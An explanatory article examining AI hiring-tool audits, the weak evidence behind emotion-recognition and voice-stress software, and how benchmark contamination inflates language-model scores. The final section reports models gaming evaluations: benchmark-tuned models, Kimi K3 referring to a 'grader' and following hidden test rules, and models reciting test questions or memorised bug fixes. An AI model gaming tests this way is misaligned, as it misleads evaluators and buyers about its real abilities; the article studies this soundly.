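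Psychologists call this consistency "reliability" and often measure it as the correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard textbook that accepts 0.80 for comparing groups but treats 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals. They conclude that the two products cannot be considered valid testing instruments.

That conclusion is fair for decisions about individuals, but the audit didn't measure how well the scores predict job performance, and unstable scores can still predict it to some degree. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any outcome can be as high as the square root of the test's reliability. A personality score with a reliability of 0.50 could in principle have a correlation of 0.71 with performance, well above any correlation in HireVue's table.

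Personality is a weak predictor of job performance. The HireVue white paper cites research in which the correlation with supervisors' performance ratings was 0.08 to 0.23 for conscientiousness and −0.08 to 0.14 for extraversion. A program that measured conscientiousness from a résumé as well as those researchers did would therefore explain at most about 5 percent of the variance in those ratings. Several products of this kind also use DiSC, a personality test whose publisher warns employers not to use it to screen applicants.

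Rhea and colleagues also describe a simpler test by one of their co-authors, the journalist Hilke Schellmann. She tried automated phone interview software, which gave scores for "English competency" even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese. A score that requires no English clearly doesn't measure English competency. The test is weaker evidence about how the software ranks people who do answer in English, since it may just have lacked a language check. HireVue says its system has such a check, and sends an interview for human review if it has very low confidence in the transcript, for instance because the candidate spoke an unexpected language.

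### Why a bias audit does not test prediction

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions, and requires employers to tell job seekers about the tools beforehand. It does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance.

Bias audits of hiring tools usually look for adverse impact, where one group passes at a substantially lower rate than another. The main measure is the adverse impact ratio, the pass rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful one. If 70 percent of women and 75 percent of men pass, the ratio is 0.93. Under a common rule of thumb from federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact.

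This calculation doesn't use anyone's job performance. A tool that ignored the interview, scored applicants at random and passed the top 30% would pass about 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. Its ratio would be close to a perfect 1, even though its scores wouldn't predict performance at all. A tool that predicts performance well could have a much worse ratio.

HireVue's white paper shows how a seller can adjust a model's gap between groups separately from its correlation with evaluators' ratings. In one example, the company changed a model to reduce a gap between men and women. The adverse impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.93, while the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.55, a change that a bias audit would miss. (The pass rates printed beside the first ratio, 53 and 80 percent, would make it 0.66.)

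Other legal scrutiny of HireVue has concerned disclosure and consent rather than whether its tools predict job performance. An Illinois law that took effect in 2020 requires employers to explain how AI analyses video interviews and to get applicants' consent. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that three applicants dropped a proposed class action in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it. They had accused the company of collecting facial and voice data without proper consent.

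To test whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, an auditor would need applicants' scores and a record of how those people later did in the job. Employers and their vendors hold this information, but only for the people hired, so the data leave out any good applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

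## Can products that claim to read emotions do so?

Emotion recognition software is designed to infer how people feel from their faces, voices or words, but the evidence that it can identify what a particular person feels is weak. Companies have sold it to advertisers, carmakers, employers and police forces. It can detect facial movements fairly well, and some products match human observers when people pose for the camera.

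These are three separate claims. Suppose an employer's video-meeting software reports that an employee called Ana is angry.

| Claim | In Ana's case | What testers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects a movement or tone of voice | Her eyebrows came down | Trained coders, or sensors on her face |
| It gives the label that observers would give | People who watch the video think she looks angry | Those people's labels |
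| It identifies what she feels | She is angry | Her own report |

Ana may have lowered her eyebrows because she was trying to read a small chart. The software would then have detected the movement correctly, and colleagues who saw only her face might agree that she looked angry, but the software's report of anger would still be false.

### How often do angry people scowl?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that nobody should infer an emotion from a face unless the link between the two meets four criteria. The first is reliability, which means that people usually make the face when they have the emotion. The second is specificity, which means that they rarely make it otherwise. The pattern must also hold across studies and populations, and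 there must be good evidence that the people studied were in that emotional state. For reliability and specificity, they treat rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.

On average, people made the expected face in only 22 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 percent across individual emotions. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay republished by Pocket, gives a figure of about 35 percent for people in urban cultures, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

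Most studies don't report how often people make the face without the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. It matters a great deal, though. Suppose that Ana's colleagues are angry in 40 of 1,000 moments on camera, and scowl in a quarter of those. Suppose they also scowl in 5 percent of the other 960 moments, because they are concentrating or confused. That makes 10 angry scowls and 48 others, so the chance that a scowling colleague is angry is

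10 / (10 + 48) = 17%

A scowl still raises the chance of anger here from 4 to 17 percent. But a program that detected every scowl and reported anger each time would be wrong about five times out of six, and it would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments.

Better cameras would not fix this, because the calculation above assumes perfect detection of facial movements. According to Barrett and colleagues, software agreed with expert coders on more than 90 percent of facial movements in ideal laboratory pictures. In a 2017 contest with more everyday images, accuracy fell below 83 percent. It has probably improved since.

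Testing whether software can identify feelings is difficult because no known pattern in the body or brain reliably indicates an emotion. Researchers mostly rely on what people say they feel, but people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. When a product's output differs from someone's own report, the report may be wrong. Sellers who want to show that their product is right also lack a reliable measure to compare it with.

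### The case that faces do reveal feelings

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of many studies and found that emotions and their full predicted expressions occurred together at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted. The intensity of the emotions and the intensity of the expressions had an average correlation of 0.30. It concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with the predicted faces. Other psychologists think this view is too pessimistic. In a reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy pointed out that the association in these data is larger than 76 percent of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in personality and social psychology.

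Both readings are reasonable, because a correlation of 0.30 is impressive for a theory of emotion but not for a product that makes judgements about Ana. A person with an above-average expression has only about a 60 percent chance of an above-average feeling, by the same calculation as for HireVue's interview scores.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues object that most earlier research used small samples and looked only for six stereotyped faces. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, they analysed people's reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. People reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures. The researchers could predict the average experience of a video's viewers very accurately from the expressions the video produced.

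The study also found that expressions varied a lot between individuals. Averaging over many viewers cancels out much of that variation, so the study is good evidence for some kinds of audience research. A film studio that records 500 people could learn which scenes are funny even if many amused viewers keep a straight face, but an employer watching Ana has only her face to judge from. Cowen also has a commercial interest in the question because he founded Hume AI, which has sold software for measuring expressions.

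*Beyond Valence and Arousal* raises another possibility, that sensitive cameras and better statistical methods could find emotional patterns that people can't see. A product that did this would sometimes be right when human observers were wrong, so its seller would need to show that it matches what people report feeling. Tests of this kind have mostly gone badly.

### Tests of face-reading products

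Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested products from eight companies on 937 short videos. In about half of the videos, people posed one of the six emotions on request. In the rest, students reacted spontaneously to film and television scenes. Human observers chose the expected label 72 percent of the time. The products averaged 54 percent, ranging from 48 to 62, and Microsoft's scored 53. A product that always answered "happiness" would have scored 29 percent, so all eight had some ability.

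Three of the products had done much better in earlier tests on posed photographs, which Dupré and colleagues cite.

| Product | Posed photographs | Posed and spontaneous videos |
|---|---|---|
| Facet (Emotient) | 97% | 62% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 89% | 57% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 73% | 50% |

The software versions and test pictures differed, so these drops don't measure the effect of posing alone. But within the 2020 comparison, the two best products came close to the observers on posed faces, and most products did worse on spontaneous ones. A likely reason is that posed expressions are closer to the standard patterns than spontaneous ones, as Krumhuber (2020) found in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. Consistent with this, a forerunner of Facet recognised 89 percent of intense, stereotypical expressions in an earlier test but only 21 percent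 of subtle ones, whereas human observers' accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 percent.

The spontaneous videos are a poor test of some emotions, since 196 of them showed happiness and only three showed anger. The people who compiled the collection also labelled the videos by their own judgement, so even a perfect score would show only that a product agreed with them about how the students looked.

*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) compared what the people in 232 videos said they had felt with how 1,383 observers and the Affdex software judged their spontaneous expressions. Both the observers and the software were poor at inferring the reported feelings. The observers' failure also counts against the software, because developers usually train these products on labels that people have given to faces.

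Observers also struggle to identify emotions in other settings. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions people reported during customer-service conversations with outside annotators' labels. Agreement was about 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A product could match the annotators exactly and still be wrong about the customers' emotions most of the time.

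Facial software seems to have particular trouble with concentration and outward calm. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian crossed in front of an automated vehicle with a dynamic driving style. For 15 of the 24 people whose faces could be analysed, the software reported a neutral expression throughout. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), users of a conversational program reported feeling attentive eight times, and the software labelled five of those as disgust. The numbers are small, but this is the same mistake as the one about Ana and her chart.

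### Voice stress analysis in an Oklahoma jail

Police use software called voice stress analysers as lie detectors. The software looks for changes in the voice that supposedly come from the stress of deceiving someone. One manufacturer said more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used its product. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports the results of tests by Kelly Damphousse and colleagues on two of the most popular programs, Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA).

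The researchers asked 319 recently arrested men whether they had used any of five drugs, then tested their urine. The urine tests provided an objective record of who had lied, and tests of emotion recognition have no such record. The men also had something to lose, unlike volunteers in a laboratory. Officials from both companies approved the questions and the test format, and the companies' certified examiners interpreted the results alongside the researchers.

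| Program | Lies flagged as deceptive | Truthful answers flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| LVA | 21% | 5% |
| CVSA | 8% | 10% |
| Reported average | 15% | 8.5% |

The researchers put the overall accuracy at about 50 percent, no better than chance, but the programs differed. CVSA flagged truthful answers slightly more often than lies, so its flags were not evidence of lying. LVA may have had some ability to detect lies, but it missed about four out of five. Its figures are uncertain because few of the men lied.

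An alarm would also be a poor reason to accuse someone. About 14 percent of the men lied, so a group of 1,000 such men would include 140 liars and 860 truthful men. At the average rates, the programs would flag 21 of the liars and 73 of the truthful men, so more than three-quarters of the men flagged would be telling the truth. The result also depends on who reads the output. The full report, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis*, gives a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.52 between experts' and novices' interpretations.

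The programs may nevertheless have made people more honest. In an earlier survey at the same jail, without voice analysis, 40 percent of arrestees had lied about recent drug use. Both groups knew that they would have to give a urine sample, but the men in the new study had also heard that a computer would detect deceptive answers. Psychologists say there is a "bogus pipeline" effect when people answer more honestly because they believe a machine can detect lies. The comparison isn't a controlled trial, because the earlier survey covered different people in different years and took 20 minutes instead of five. If the effect is real, a laptop running no analysis might work equally well. The effect might also fade as people learn how inaccurate the programs are.

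Most makers of these programs say their products detect tiny tremors in the voice, not lies. But tremors are of little use to a police department unless they show that a suspect is lying. Critics have also linked the technology to false confessions.

### Which input carries the result?

Newer systems combine faces, voices and words, and researchers often ablate one input at a time. Many of these ablations use MELD, a collection of scenes from the television series *Friends* in which annotators labelled the emotion of each line. These tests therefore measure whether a system's labels match the annotators' labels for emotions performed by actors.

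*MVFA* (2026) reports 67.4 percent accuracy on MELD using words, voices and faces. Without the voices, accuracy was 66.6 percent, a difference of about 19 lines in the standard test set, which could easily be due to chance. Without the words, it fell to 47.2 percent. Nearly half of the test lines are labeled "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right about as often as one that used only faces and voices.

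*SURE* (2026) also found that words were the most useful signal in IEMOCAP, a set of recordings of actors in conversation. On F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, words alone scored about 11 points higher than the voice alone and about 29 points higher than the face alone. But how much the face and voice matter varies by dataset. In *Expert-Guided Multimodal Fusion for Unified Emotion and Sentiment Analysis* (2026), removing both lowered performance by 5.9 percent on MELD and by 17 percent on a Chinese dataset.

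Some of these ablations are hard to interpret because words can reach a system by more than one route. *CLEAR* (2026) found that removing a set of acoustic cues lowered performance on IEMOCAP by 3.5 points, while removing a set of text cues lowered it by only 1.8. But the system also received the dialogue history through another component, so it never lost the words entirely. *HumanSense* (2025) found that adding sound to video helped a model judge people's rapport and relationships, and that then adding a transcript helped very little. The likely reason is that the sound already contained the words.

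The same problem affects a test of seven recent multimodal models, which can take in pictures, sound and text. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) blurred, damaged or removed parts of the input in 2,000 video clips. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an overall F1 of 47 percent, where guessing among the seven emotions would give about 14. When facial detail was poor, removing the sound as well lowered Gemini's score from 50 to 37 percent and one Qwen model's from 47 to 31. This shows that sound matters, but not whether the models use the tone of voice or the words. Testers could find out by replacing the speech with a flat synthetic reading of the same words. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

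Context helps too, for both people and machines. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe the emotions of people doing craft work with a robot. Its descriptions scored 0.860, out of a maximum of 1, for similarity in meaning to those of human observers. An older system that produced phrases such as "neutral person" scored 0.771, so the scale gives high scores even to weak answers. When both systems had to choose one emotion from a list, Gemini's small lead was not statistically significant. Gemini was more clearly ahead at identifying the objects around the person.

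In a second study, Hong and colleagues had a robot make a mistake and then apologise. Participants preferred a robot that adapted its apology to the emotion Gemini had inferred over one that read out a fixed script, but they may just have liked hearing a freshly written apology. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the emotion reading by also having the robot adapt its apology to a different participant's emotion.

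### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU ban

Microsoft used to advertise a service that would detect people's emotions from video of their faces. Barrett and colleagues noted that its website described emotions such as anger and contempt as "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions. In June 2022 the company closed the feature to new customers, and Brandon How reported in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* that existing customers would lose it on 30 June 2023. According to Fortune (2022), Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that AI systems must be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve". Crampton also cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people.

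Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft's decision to stop inferring emotions applied only to its Azure Face services. The company kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people with visual impairments. Other companies kept selling emotion-recognition products, including FaceReader and MorphCast, two of the products that Dupré and colleagues had tested.

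Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are much the same reasons Barrett and colleagues gave. In other settings, such as shops, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

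The Act also distinguishes detecting a movement, such as a smile, from inferring an emotion. Software that only detects smiles falls outside its definition of emotion recognition, as does software that detects pain or fatigue. A vendor that says it measures only expressions may therefore be describing a legal product, as long as its customers don't use the results to infer emotions.

The definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it leaves out software that analyses written text. Yet words accounted for most of the result in several of the ablations, and HireVue now scores only the transcript of an interview. An employer in the EU can still run a program that labels employees' emails as angry without breaking this ban, though data protection law may restrict it.

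## How much of a language model's benchmark score survives on fresh questions?

Developers advertise new language models with their benchmark scores, but many benchmarks are public, so their questions or answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can let a model score well without much of the ability that the score is supposed to show. When researchers try to remove its effect, some models keep nearly all of their score, while one recent model keeps almost none of its score on a well-known programming benchmark, at least under a harsh way of counting.

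### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes public benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a benchmark can get into the training data. A scraped collection may contain the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials, published solutions and the example questions and answers used in later training may repeat its questions. Some developers may also include the test on purpose. Filtering out exact copies helps, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that it leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic text.

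*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures how much leaked test questions raise a model's score. The researchers trained dozens of small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. Training for longer on fresh text reduced the gain. The largest model had only 344 million weights, so the figure of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models.

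A developer can also raise a score without using the test questions, by writing similar practice questions, training the model on the expected answer format, or guessing what the automatic grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study from the research groups GAIR and Xinxu AI, distinguishes this tuning from leaking, in which the model is trained on the test questions themselves.

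Tuning a model for a benchmark can teach it a real skill, but often a narrow one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The tuned models did much better on SWE-bench than the models they were built from, but generally no better on other coding tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3's coding scores rivalled those of the best closed models, but that it performed only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's biology tests. That gap may have causes other than tuning, since a model can be good at coding and weak at biology. The better evidence of tuning is that Kimi K3 kept mentioning a "grader" in its reasoning, even when there wasn't one.

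### Writing new questions of the same kind

The most direct check is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without AI help, and at first kept them private.

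A lower score on GSM1k means little if its problems are harder than GSM8K's, so the researchers compared the two sets in several ways. They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and offered a reward for picking out the GSM1k problem. People picked it 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

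The worst-affected model available in mid-2024 scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whereas the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But even the affected models had some real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

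A model that has seen the old questions can still pass this check if it could have solved them anyway. Zhang and colleagues think this happened with Mistral Large, the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, because the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. The check also can't separate leaking from tuning. It misses small effects, since chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points in either direction for a model that scores 80 percent on both tests. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent test isn't necessarily clean.

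Rewording old questions is cheaper than writing new ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, after adjusting for the same gap in clean models. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. But the method missed every model that had been trained on the reworded questions. Rewording can also make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday events, even clean models lost about 21 points, so a tester without a clean model for comparison would have mistaken the added difficulty for contamination in every model.

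### Changing a familiar task

Researchers can also alter a familiar task and see whether the model adapts. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase file names. The GAIR team ran two models on both the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, so both kept about four-fifths of their original score.

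If familiarity caused these drops, tuning is a more likely explanation than leaked solutions. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects the tasks involve.

But the altered tasks may be harder. An unusual requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and the revised grading tests may contain mistakes. With only 89 tasks, chance could matter too. If each model had made one attempt per task and the two versions weren't paired, the margin of error would be 12 to 13 points. The real margin should be smaller, since the models had several attempts at matched tasks, but the study doesn't report one. Testing both versions on a group of programmers, or on a model that had never seen DeepSWE, could show how much harder the new one is. The drops could also understate the effect of familiarity,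 because much of each task stayed the same.

The GAIR team found more specific signs of leaking in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose grading tests are hidden from the model. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While it was solving 63 tasks, its output included what appeared to be hidden rules in nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

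An automatic judge made these counts. Some of the matches could be good guesses, since vocal ranges are standard musical knowledge. But Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. The model kept following the hidden rule, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

### Getting a model to recite the test

A base model is a language model not yet trained to hold a conversation, so it continues whatever text it receives. Testers usually give it a few solved examples and a question, then cut off the output after the answer. The GAIR team tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after the answer.

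Some of the models went on to write out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, then reproduced the next four problems in order with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in its prompt.

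| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

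ERNIE recited long runs of questions in the order of the test set, which suggests that its training data included the test files. This is about as strong as evidence of contamination can get without access to the training data, but it doesn't show whether anyone included the files deliberately.

Some matches are misleading. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that is given one sentence can often write the other. All four models "recited" between 12 and 15 percent of that benchmark. Conversely, a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test or on paraphrases of it.

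The method works better on base models than on the chatbots people buy, because those chatbots don't normally continue a list of exam questions. Testers can instead hide part of a question and ask the chatbot to guess it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden parts of existing benchmarks much more often than those of newly generated questions.

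### Marking the recited questions wrong

To estimate how much the leaks had raised the base models' scores, the GAIR team rescored the models, marking every recited question wrong and leaving the total number of questions unchanged.

| Base model | Average on 20 benchmarks | With recited questions marked wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
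| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA account for 14 of the 16.6 points it loses, and its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66. DeepSeek's small loss is, if anything, overstated, because about a third of it comes from the misleading WinoGrande matches.

The new score is a lower bound on what a model would have scored if the recited questions had been new to it. Marking them all wrong assumes that it could not have solved any of them, which is very unlikely. If it could have solved a share *a* of them unaided, then

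score on fresh questions = rescored result + *a* × percentage of questions recited

For ERNIE on OpenBookQA, this is 14.2 + *a* × 85.4, which could be anything from 14.2 to 99.6.

One way to estimate *a* is to look at the questions ERNIE didn't recite. The published figures imply that it got about 97 percent of those right on OpenBookQA and 86 percent on GSM8K, so it may have needed little help from memory on those two benchmarks. On GPQA it got about 76 percent of the recited questions right but only 50 percent of the others, which suggests that memory helped a lot, unless the recited questions were easier. The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives an average of about 84, still well ahead of the other three models.

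That estimate is probably too generous, because ERNIE may have seen many of the questions that it didn't recite in full. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval but grades the answers more thoroughly. ERNIE recited the text of 98.8 percent of its problems, but its code exactly matched the reference solution in only 6.1 percent. The strict rule therefore left ERNIE with a score of 78.66 on problems that it had evidently seen. When the researchers also counted questions whose text ERNIE recited without the answer, its overall average fell to 60.93.

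ERNIE's true average on fresh questions could therefore be close to its original score or far below it. Even the lower bound accounts only for the leaks the researchers detected. Running the model on new questions of equal difficulty would narrow the range much more than further rescoring would.

### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Developers widely reported scores on it when they launched models.

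In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Flawed tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, and models' memory of the solutions raises them.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, to look for flawed tests. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. For example, one problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description.

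The 59.4 percent figure covers only the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them. The flawed ones number 82, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems probably have a lower rate of such flaws, since o3 solved them reliably.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised solutions, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, though OpenAI didn't say how many. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of both the description and the fix.

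Memory can be particularly useful when a test is flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model with no memory of the benchmark could score at most 83.6 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, and that number alone can't show how much was skill. (In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the flawed test would be the more worrying error, since it could hide a real ability.)

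A model that can recite part of a problem doesn't necessarily solve it from memory. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine of the problems, five times each in separate sessions. On two problems that OpenAI had used as examples of contamination, the model gave the same fix all five times, within seconds and without any analysis. On OpenAI's third example, it analysed the bug and wrote varied fixes. OpenAI's evidence for that example came from an earlier model, Opus 4.5, which had quoted lines that the fix deleted. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so quoting them is weaker evidence of contamination than reproducing a new solution.

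OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it too. The Decoder reported that the company found roughly 30 percent of the tasks broken. In one, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. This time OpenAI didn't recommend a specific replacement.

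### How much do memorised bug fixes help?

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how contamination affects published coding scores. They first tested whether a model had trained on a software project by giving it the beginnings of distinctive lines of code and checking whether it could complete them. They then checked whether the fix for each bug was still in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff. They excluded the problems that met both conditions and calculated the score on the rest.

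On SWE-bench Verified, the ten best entries lost between 5.2 and 11.8 percent of their original score. The entry with the largest loss solved 70.4 percent of the original 500 problems (352) and 62.1 percent of the 174 that remained (108). On the Java problems in Multi-SWE-bench, the largest loss among the top ten was 55.9 percent. That entry used Meta's Llama 4 and solved 20 of the original 128 problems and 4 of the 58 that remained. The percentage is very unstable with numbers this small, and one more success among the 58 would have reduced the loss to 45 percent.

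These losses are partly due to a harder mix of problems. Problems that experts rated at one to four hours of work make up 8 percent of the full SWE-bench Verified set but 14 percent of the problems that remain. The entry with the 11.8 percent loss would have fallen from 70.4 to 67.3 percent even if it had kept the same success rate at each level of difficulty, so the harder mix explains about 3 of the 8 points it lost. Contamination may explain some or all of the other 5, though the remaining problems could also be harder in ways that the ratings don't capture.

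Newer models have lost less. The best entry using GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 42.5 percent of its score on SWE-bench Verified, while the best one using Doubao-Seed, from 2025, lost 5.2 percent. Stronger models can probably solve more of the problems without having seen the fix, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for arithmetic.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) looked for copied code in solutions to *SWE Atlas*, their benchmark of new tasks in existing public projects. For each successful solution, they divided the number of added lines it shared with the reference solution by the number of distinct lines in either, so an exact copy would score 1. On code-reorganising tasks, the average was 0.35 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some overlap is natural on these tasks because they often involve moving existing lines. On test-writing tasks, the averages were 0.08 to 0.11.

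Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model may reproduce the idea behind a memorized fix in different code, which is one reason Wu and colleagues didn't rely on comparing solutions. The two results are compatible, because exposure to a fix could make a model somewhat more likely to find it even though the models in *SWE Atlas* rarely, if ever, copied whole solutions.

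### Scores and rankings

Contamination can raise scores without changing the ranking of models much. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on the original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In their simulation, the order changed noticeably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 points over others. The base models in the GAIR study differed by far more than 16 points on several benchmarks, which is how ERNIE could go from first to last after rescoring.

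Buyers who only want to know which model is better can therefore often rely on a contaminated leaderboard, but they can't tell in advance when one model has had much more exposure to the questions than its rivals. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

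The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average loss of 1.5 points would fit within the 2-point margin that Singh used for compressed models, although the GAIR team didn't set a margin in advance. Losses of 5 to 20 percent are common in the studies of recent coding models, and some of that probably reflects harder tasks. The largest loss is ERNIE's on HumanEval, where more than 96 of its 100 points came from problems it could recite. No one has shown how many of those problems it could have solved without having seen them.

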